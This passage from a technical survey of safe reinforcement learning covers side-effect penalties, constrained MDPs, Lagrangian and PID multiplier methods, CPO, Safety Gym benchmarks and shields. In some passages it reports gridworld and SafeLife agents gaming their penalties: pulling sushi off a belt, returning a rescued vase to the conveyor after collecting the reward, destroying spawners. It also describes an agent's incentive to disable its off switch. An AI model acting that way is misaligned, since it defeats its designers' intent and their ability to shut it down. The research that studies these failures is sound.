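They prefer a penalty to a strict rule because some tasks require irreversible changes. A rule against all such changes would forbid a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few steps saved by hitting a vase instead of going around it do not justify the penalty for breaking it.

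A simple deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where the maximum is over all policies and γᵣ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If γᵣ is 1, it is simply the best available probability of ever arriving. The penalty could then be 1 − R(s; s′), known as unreachability.

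This measure has a serious weakness because its penalty reaches the maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline becomes unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs the same penalty as breaking one. In the box task described earlier, even the safe push is irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes receive the maximum penalty, so the agent chooses the shorter route.

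Relative reachability instead counts how many possible futures the agent has closed off:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than pushing the box aside.

We can calculate this for the robot with two routes, taking γᵣ = 1 and comparing each move with waiting. While the object is intact, the robot can occupy 10 positions (S, A, G and the seven positions along the long route). Once the object is broken, the robot can occupy those 10 and also V and B, which makes 22 states in all. Driving from A to V puts the 10 intact states permanently out of reach, so d = 10/22, or about 0.45. The moves along the long route are reversible and incur no penalty. (This leaves out the final move into G, which ends the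 episode on either route.) The robot therefore takes the long route when λ exceeds 8.8. It needs to know how driving through V changes the world, but not that the object is fragile or valuable.

### What a poor baseline rewards

Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing the deviation measure. Using the agent's starting state, the obvious choice, can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent receives a penalty when the customer eats it. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

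Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent an incentive to undo its own task. In a second test, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

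The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, so it has no reason to reverse the rescue. Some effects are delayed. For example, putting a vase on the belt causes no damage for several steps. To catch these effects, the penalty calculation must compare what would follow if the agent took the action and then did nothing with what would follow if it did nothing from the start.

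| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at the beginning of the episode | Blocking changes that other people or natural processes cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Causing harm that would also follow from doing nothing now |

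The stepwise inaction baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent lets go of the wheel. The penalty is measured against that crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on an agent that learned with a table of Q-values in four small gridworlds. Relative reachability with stepwise inaction performed almost perfectly in the sushi, vase and box tests, while unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. They acknowledge that the results are a proof of concept. They used a perfect model of the environment to predict the effects of inaction, and they chose λ separately for each penalty and environment by trying eight values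 and keeping the one with the best hidden score. A designer working with an unfamiliar building would have to choose λ again without such a score.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is impossible in a large environment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. The agent does not pursue these, but it learns how well it could. If Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary reward Rᵢ and ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the new reward is:

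R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP), and its baseline is stepwise inaction. Suppose the agent has a single auxiliary reward and could earn 10 units of it after waiting, 9.9 after taking a step, and 6 after breaking something. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.007 for the step and about 0.27 for the breakage.

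The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal is often correlated with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will often stay able to achieve the goal its designers should have specified. In their crate-pushing test, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. If these abilities were unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

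AUP penalises increases in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards as well as decreases. It penalises increases because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, which would let it earn more of nearly every auxiliary reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out a disadvantage: AUP also penalises changes that people would welcome.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

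| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP that penalises only decreases | Off switch |
| AUP without planning | Off switch |
| AUP with planning | None |

The version that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. Without planning, the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and disabling it then, and these outcomes differ little. In a worked example with γ = 0.996, this gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would give 250. The table also doesn't show that random goals are better than reachability, because Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it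 uses the same baseline and penalises increases as well as decreases.

Too large a penalty weight λ again prevents the agent from doing its task, and here the threshold is exactly 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no auxiliary reward, so that step incurs a penalty of λ. The goal gives a reward of 1, so the final step earns 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ exceeded 1.

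### SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states and one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns have no effect on its reward, but they are fragile and often in the way. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

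To measure side effects, the researchers run the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished and compare the cells' average positions with those from a run where the agent did nothing. The distance between the two reflects how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. Agents may not train on this measure. The goal is to find methods that work for side effects nobody has listed. Penalising damage to green cells directly would be easy but would defeat that goal.

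Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, excluding goals and the agent's position. They tested the agents ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per task. The table gives averages, with side effects as a fraction of the maximum.

| Task | λ | Share of task completed | Steps | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
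|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | – |
| Create patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| Create patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
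| Remove patterns near spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the levels without spawners, a weight of λ = 1 reduced green side effects by 30 to 40% and lowered the agent's performance by roughly a tenth. Larger weights made the agent safer mainly by making it do less. The levels with spawners show the sushi problem on a larger scale. The penalty counts newly spawned cells as changes from the starting state, so the agent learned to destroy the spawners. Even at λ = 0.5, yellow side effects rose from 0.09, about what random variation alone produces, to 0.91.

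In a navigation task where the agent only had to reach an exit, the penalty had no benefit. A penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7%, while green side effects rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife. Random rewards over billions of states would be too hard to learn, so they had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on the task with the AUP penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

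| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

AUP's most impressive result is in the last row, where it earned more reward than PPO with less than half the side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there. In the levels without spawners, the starting-state penalty was often safer than AUP, although its agents earned less reward. When nothing changes by itself, the agent causes every difference from the starting state, so this crude baseline is adequate.

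Surprisingly, AUP sometimes increased the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work partly as a shaping reward and help the agent learn. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns optimal policies, because PPO had not found an optimal policy in these levels.

These results warrant caution because the main comparison tested agents on the same sets of eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and the researchers could not explain why. The weight again affected behavior, with the agent becoming more conservative at λ = 0.5 and no longer moving at higher values.

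*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal instead of subtracting that signal from the task agent's reward. The aim is to reuse the safety agent across tasks. The tests used levels that the agents had not seen in training.

### Attempts to set the weight automatically

In all the sources so far, someone had to find a workable λ by trial and error. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) describe how this failed for a real robot with six telescopic legs, which they wanted to stand up from random positions without damaging itself. They wrote five reward functions by hand, each combining a term for the robot's pose with a penalty of 1 for falling over. In simulation, none of the resulting policies reached the upright position.

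They then dropped the reward and expressed the task as a list of constraints, whose weights the algorithm adjusted during training. The robot learned to stand in simulation, and the same policy worked on the physical robot without further training. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every possible reward function would have failed. The comparison also favours their method somewhat, since the constraints covered the body's tilt and its contact with the floor, and the five rewards had no separate terms for these.

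*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to AUP and adjusts λ while the agent is operating. It replaces the auxiliary Q-values with more general scores and sets λ with conformal methods, statistical techniques that use the errors observed so far to keep the future error rate near a chosen level. This provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds after a finite number of steps. The robot's owner could then specify a breakage rate and let the algorithm set the exchange rate between steps and broken objects. The owner would still have to report breakages, and the guarantee would not cover any particular trip past the object.

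## Constrained reinforcement learning

An owner who can state an acceptable breakage rate, but not a penalty weight, can use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. A CMDP adds a cost function and a cost budget d to an ordinary MDP, and the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. A policy is feasible if it stays within the budget. The designer can add further costs, each with its own budget. If the problem is small and the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming finds an optimal policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that methods were lacking for larger problems such as controlling a walking robot, where the agent has to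 learn from experience.

### A budget of one breakage in ten

Suppose the owner sets a budget of 0.1 breakages per trip. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 12 + 4p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within the budget therefore takes the short route at random with probability 0.1, for an expected return of 12.4. A CMDP may thus have no deterministic optimal policy, unlike an ordinary MDP, which always has one.

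To apply an ordinary learning algorithm, we can multiply the excess cost by a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the return. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(p, λ) = 12 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1)

The multiplier λ plays the same role as the penalty weight in the previous section. The only new term, 0.1λ, is the same for every policy, so maximising L for a fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The maximum of L over policies, as a function of λ, is called the dual function.

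| λ | Route that maximises L | Dual function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | 16 |
| 2 | Short | 14.2 |
| 4 | Either, or any mixture | 12.4 |
| 6 | Long | 12.6 |
| 10 | Long | 13 |

Every value in the last column is an upper bound on the return of any policy within the budget. Such a policy has no excess cost, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. The lowest upper bound is 12.4, at λ = 4, which equals the return of the best feasible policy.

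*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two numbers are equal whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. The proof relies on mixing policies. Given the best policies for two different budgets, there is always a third policy whose return and cost are averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, which makes the duality gap zero. For the robot, the best return is 12 + 4d for budgets d up to 1. The slope, 4, equals the best λ, so the multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises with the budget. Allowing 0.01 more breakages per trip would add 0.04 to the return.

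The result requires policies that can randomise. If the robot had to choose one door permanently, the best return within the budget would be 12, but the dual function would still give 12.4. A gap can also arise when the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows with a worked example.

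### The right price without the right policy

Solving the dual problem gives the owner the best return and the multiplier λ, but not the policy. As the previous section showed, every mixture of the two routes is equally good at λ = 4, so no fixed penalty makes the one-in-ten mixture the only optimal one.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that weighted rewards can fail to single out the right policy in quite natural tasks. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. It earns λ₁ or λ₂ for each step in a region and 1 for each step in between. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in between, which is too much. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent moves to the region with that weight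 and stays there. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. No pair of weights therefore singles out the policy that solves the task, which chooses between its two available moves with equal probability.

### Adjusting the multiplier during training

In practice, nobody knows the best λ in advance, so the algorithm changes it in response to the observed cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − budget))

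If the cost is above the budget, λ rises and the next policy is trained with a heavier penalty on cost. If the cost is below the budget, λ falls. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The table shows the updates for the robot with η = 1, assuming that it finds the best route for the current λ before each update and takes the long route when the two routes tie.

| Update | λ before | Route | Change in λ | λ after |
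|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Short | +0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Short | +0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Short | +0.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | Short | +0.9 | 4.5 |
| 6 to 11 | 4.5 falling to 4.0 | Long | −0.1 each | 3.9 |
| 12 | 3.9 | Short | +0.9 | 4.8 |
| 13 to 21 | 4.8 falling to 4.0 | Long | −0.1 each | 3.9 |
| 22 | 3.9 | Short | +0.9 | 4.8 |

From update 12 on, the robot breaks the object in one update out of ten. With one trip per update, it breaks 14 objects in the first 100 trips and 104 in the first 1,000. The average approaches the budget because λ is a running total of the excess cost. As long as λ stays below 5, so does the total excess, however many trips the robot makes.

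But neither λ nor the policy ever settles. If the designer stops training at an arbitrary point and keeps the latest policy, the robot will either always break the object or never break it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result under conditions similar to those for the zero gap. The sequence of actions satisfies the constraint in the long run with probability 1, and its average reward comes close to the best possible, but the policies need not converge. In principle, the designer could choose at random among all the policies from training, but with neural networks that would mean storing every one.

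Their solution, state augmentation, makes λ part of the agent's observation. During training, the agent learns how to behave for every value of λ. In operation, its parameters stay fixed while the update rule continues to change λ, which switches the agent between behaviours. In a test that required the agent to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

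State augmentation also lets an owner set the budget after training, because the term that contains the budget is the same for every policy. Changing the budget from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, would only require changing the update rule. However, the agent must have trained with the cost, so this would not help a policy trained only on task reward.

### Oscillation and PID control

In the table, the robot finds the best route for each λ immediately. A neural network takes many updates to change its behaviour, and meanwhile λ continues to rise. For example, if training starts with a task-only policy (p = 1) and λ = 0, and each update changes p by only 0.05(4 − λ), within the limits of 0 and 1, the multiplier climbs to about 8.0, twice the required value. The robot then avoids the short route completely for 40 updates while λ falls back to 4.

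Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. A rule that adds up past errors is called integral control, and it tends to overshoot. The multiplier rises for as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes back within the limit, when the penalty should already be falling. They add two terms:

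λ = max(0, K_I · I + K_P · (cost − budget) + K_D · (increase in cost since the last update))

I is the running total of the excess cost and cannot fall below zero. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the current excess and disappears as soon as the cost is back within the budget. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to rising cost even before it reaches the budget, and is zero when the cost falls. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

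For the slow-learning robot, a proportional term with K_P = 5 makes a large difference:

| | Ordinary update | With proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| Highest λ | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Expected breakages in the first 12 updates | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Later behaviour | No short trips for 40 updates | p returns to 0.1 within 30 updates and stays close to it |

Here the policy does settle on the one-in-ten mixture. At λ = 4, changing p does not improve the robot's penalized reward, but the running total keeps changing until p is 0.1. This feedback selects the mixture, which the penalty alone could not do.

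Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from Safety Gym, a benchmark described below. In most environments, the ordinary update made the cost oscillate or fall back slowly after overshooting the limit. A larger K_I removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and returns fell. The proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training while keeping returns high, and it made the choice of K_I matter less. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

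*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the Lagrange multiplier with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances. It treats the ordinary and PID update rules as special cases. Its results so far come from simulation.

### Constrained policy optimization

An agent trained with a multiplier usually exceeds the budget many times before training ends. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget.

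Measuring a new policy's cost would require running it, so CPO instead estimates the cost from episodes that the current policy has produced. These estimates are reliable only for policies that behave similarly to the current one, so CPO restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies within a distance δ of the current policy. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ.

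At each update, CPO selects the policy in the trust region with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. It recalculates the multiplier from scratch each time, so an outdated value cannot carry over. If no policy in the region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible, regardless of return. In either case, it shortens the step if the estimates still show a violation.

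When a constraint is added after training on task reward, the recovery step comes first. Suppose the robot takes the short route with p = 0.9 when the owner introduces the budget, and δ = 0.01 applies to its choice of door. One update can lower p only to about 0.86, and the robot needs about 13 updates to reach 0.1. A robot that started on the long route would gradually increase p and stop at 0.1.

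Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost after each normal update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses a single action. The bound shows that smaller steps are safer, but it is very loose for long tasks. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is about 1,400, so even ε = 0.1 would allow an excess of 140.

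In practice, CPO did much better than the bound suggests. The researchers trained simulated robots to run in a circle wider than the permitted area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept costs close to the limit throughout training, while an agent with an adjustable multiplier sometimes went well over it. In one task, that agent's costs jumped when it learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. A fixed penalty worked even less well. When a four-legged robot was trained to run in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

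### Safety Gym

These tests used a handful of tasks that the researchers had designed themselves. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym so that researchers could compare methods on the same problems. It contains 18 constrained environments, in which one of three simulated robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robots are a point that moves and turns, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The obstacles include fragile vases, moving objects and areas that the robot must not enter, and their positions change every episode. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1, and the researchers set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

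They compared unconstrained PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) with versions of both that use an adjustable multiplier, and with CPO, which builds on TRPO. The table shows averages over all 18 environments relative to unconstrained PPO. Excess cost counts only the amount above the budget at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost per step over all of training |
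|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost, but the agents lost between two thirds and three quarters of their return. Doggo did worst. Without constraints, it learned to walk and earn reward, but with a multiplier its return was at most about 5% of PPO's. The constrained Doggo had to learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, and Ray and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggled to do both.

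CPO's result was surprising because it reversed the earlier comparison. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and suspect that the new environments are harder. They also left out a learned predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used, which adds cost when the agent is likely to enter an unsafe state soon. This may explain part of the difference, although the original CPO nearly met its budgets without the predictor. The comparison used three random seeds and hand-tuned settings, which Ray and colleagues warn may not show each method at its best.

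### Results from 2026

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a newer suite that has become the most widely used benchmark of this kind. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) adapted several of the Safety-Gymnasium navigation and speed-limit tasks to run on graphics processors and added new tasks, such as walking under a low ceiling. Their faster simulator let them train each method with ten seeds on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The next table shows the share of tasks in which the final policy's average cost was below 25, and how often each method had the highest return among the methods that met this limit.

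| Method | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe return (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO with multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPO Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

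P3O increases its penalty while the agent exceeds the budget, FOCOPS restricts updates to a trust region, and CRPO alternates between improving return and reducing cost. Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state.

Agents trained with the ordinary multiplier stayed within the budget most reliably, but as in 2019, they rarely earned the highest return. P3O and FOCOPS had the best safe return in 14 of the 24 cases, although each exceeded the budget in some of the others. The PID version was safe less often overall than the ordinary multiplier. This doesn't contradict Stooke and colleagues' results, because they measured excess cost during training and the table covers only the final policies.

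Safety constraints do not always reduce task performance much. In one episode of the easiest navigation task, a CRPO agent avoided most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while an unconstrained agent drove straight through them and reached 33.

Tomilin and colleagues also found that rankings depend on details that have little to do with safety. Changing PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy raised the return of three methods in a box-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, moving them ahead of FOCOPS. With only three seeds, the 95% confidence interval on a score extended about 40% of the mean in each direction, so small differences in older comparisons may be noise. Agents that learned from camera images had lower returns and exceeded the budget more often, and in five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful from images.

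### Expected cost, tail risk and certainty

All the budgets so far limit an average. Stricter constraints differ in how they treat unusual episodes. A chance constraint limits the probability that total cost reaches a given level. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the costliest 5%. An almost-sure constraint requires the agent to stay within the budget with probability 1.

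| Constraint on the robot | Highest p allowed | Return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 breakages per trip on average | 0.1 | 12.4 |
| A breakage on at most 5% of trips | 0.05 | 12.2 |
| At most 0.1 breakages on average in the worst tenth of trips | 0.01 | 12.04 |
| No breakages, with probability 1 | 0 | 12 |

The differences are larger when harms vary in size. Suppose one robot causes a harm of 1 on every tenth trip, and another causes a harm of 100 once in a thousand trips. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip. The chance constraint in the table rejects the first robot and accepts the second, because it counts accidents regardless of their size. The average harm over the worst 1% of trips is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second, so a CVaR constraint at that level can identify the second as more dangerous.

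Trust-region methods exist for several of these constraints. *TRC* (2023) limits CVaR, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) is designed to satisfy a limit at every state with high probability. If the limit applies to each state, the multiplier can also vary by state. According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which applies this idea to driving, the best multiplier is zero in safe states, finite on the boundary of the safe region, and infinite where the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint.

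Another approach adds the accumulated cost to the agent's state. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this for expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints. Suppose our robot makes ten trips a day, someone replaces the object after each breakage, and the owner allows one breakage a day. A robot that takes the short route at random with probability p = 0.1 breaks one object a day on average, but it breaks two or more on about 26% of days. A robot that tracks its remaining budget can take the short route once and the long route nine times, which earns the same average return of 12.4 per trip and never exceeds the limit.

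Sauté gives the agent its usual reward while some budget remains and, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes it, a reward of minus infinity afterwards. In theory, any policy with a finite return then satisfies the constraint almost surely. In practice, a learning algorithm has to use a finite penalty and an imperfect policy. In CRAX, Sauté stayed within the budget in only a quarter of the tasks, even though the test measured only average cost.

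"Almost surely" is a weaker guarantee in the result of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues than in Sauté. The guarantee applies only to the average over an infinitely long run, so any number of early episodes can be bad as long as later ones make up for them.

### Rare catastrophes within the budget

An expected-cost budget allows rare catastrophes. A Safety Gym robot that has no unsafe interactions in 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a forbidden area averages a cost of 25 per episode, exactly on the limit. A researcher who looked only at the average could not distinguish it from a robot that touches an obstacle 25 times in every episode.

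The designer can assign higher costs to worse harms. If breaking an object costs 1 and injuring a person costs 1,000, a budget of 0.1 per trip allows at most one injury in 10,000 trips on average. This limits how often injuries happen but still permits them, and the designer again has to choose relative weights, this time between different harms.

The owner could also set the budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means harm has probability zero. This works for the original robot. The multiplier rises by 1 with every breakage and never falls, so after four or five breakages the robot switches permanently to the long route. But if every route carries some risk, the multiplier keeps rising until the robot waits at S, as it did under a very large fixed penalty, and waiting is the correct solution to the problem as the owner stated it. A zero budget also leaves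 no policy with a cost strictly below the limit, so the usual condition for a zero duality gap no longer holds.

CVaR and almost-sure constraints address the objection more directly, but rare harms remain as hard to learn from as they were with penalties. An agent that estimates the average cost of its worst 1% of episodes learns about that average from only one episode in a hundred. Ray and colleagues add that standard algorithms without a model or stored experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. For harms that must not happen even once, limiting learned averages is therefore a poor substitute for checking each action before the agent takes it.

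### Constraints or hand-set penalties

Ray and colleagues argue that constraints should be the standard way to express safety requirements, mainly because a designer who knows what level of harm is acceptable cannot translate it into a penalty weight without training an agent to see what happens. Usable weights also vary between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights in five environments and recorded the largest one up to which agents kept more than 75% of their unpenalised return. This limit was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

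Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which improvement isn't useful, and that a budget expresses this directly. A rule against hitting people applies to any task, whereas a reward for assembling one product provides little guidance for assembling another. They therefore expect learned constraints to transfer between tasks better than learned rewards, although they present this as a conjecture.

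Critics object that constraints merely move the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Someone still has to write the cost function, and an agent that satisfies a badly written one can be as dangerous as an agent with a badly written reward. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they learn rewards. This is a fair answer to the claim that constrained reinforcement learning competes with learning from human feedback, but the learned cost function can still be wrong.

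Paternain and colleagues point out that, by the duality result, budgets and penalty weights describe the same set of trade-offs between return and cost. A designer willing to try enough weights could therefore reach the same results as with a budget, apart from mixtures such as the robot's. The advantage of a budget is that the designer can state it before training.

Unlike a penalty, a budget has the disadvantage that cost below the limit has no effect on which policy is best, so the indifference described earlier returns on a smaller scale. With a budget of 0.1, the robot breaks the object one time in ten, which raises its average return by 0.4. If the short route were better by only 0.01, the best policy would still break just as many objects, for an average gain of 0.001. A penalty weight of 1 would prevent all of those breakages. A designer can combine the two by adding a small fixed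 penalty to the reward and keeping the budget as an upper limit, but must then choose a weight again.

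## Shields and safety filters

For the robot with two routes, a shield (control engineers call it a safety filter) only has to block the move from A to V. Most systems need more than a list of forbidden moves, because harm may become unavoidable well before it happens.

### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose a heavier robot is driving along a corridor towards a vase. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, up to a maximum of 3, and it then moves forward that many cells. If the robot has five free cells ahead and keeps its speed at 3, it ends the step with two free cells ahead. A check of the next state alone would allow this move, because the vase is still intact. But the robot can no longer stop in time, since even braking as hard as it can, it moves forward two cells and then one more, which breaks the vase.

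The designer can find such traps by working backwards. She starts with every state in which the vase is intact and removes those where every action breaks it immediately. These are speed 2 with no free cells and speed 3 with fewer than two. She then removes any state where every action either breaks the vase or leads to a state already removed, which eliminates speed 3 with two free cells. Repeating this step removes nothing more, so the calculation is complete. The robot needs at least one free cell at speed 2 and three at speed 3.

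The remaining states are those from which the robot can always avoid the vase. The shield allows an action only if the next state is also in this set. If the robot is moving at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, the shield therefore makes it slow down to 2.

### Building a shield from a rule and a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, automate this calculation for rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inlet valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds. Part of the rule reads:

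G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The last part means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A matching formula covers opening the valve.

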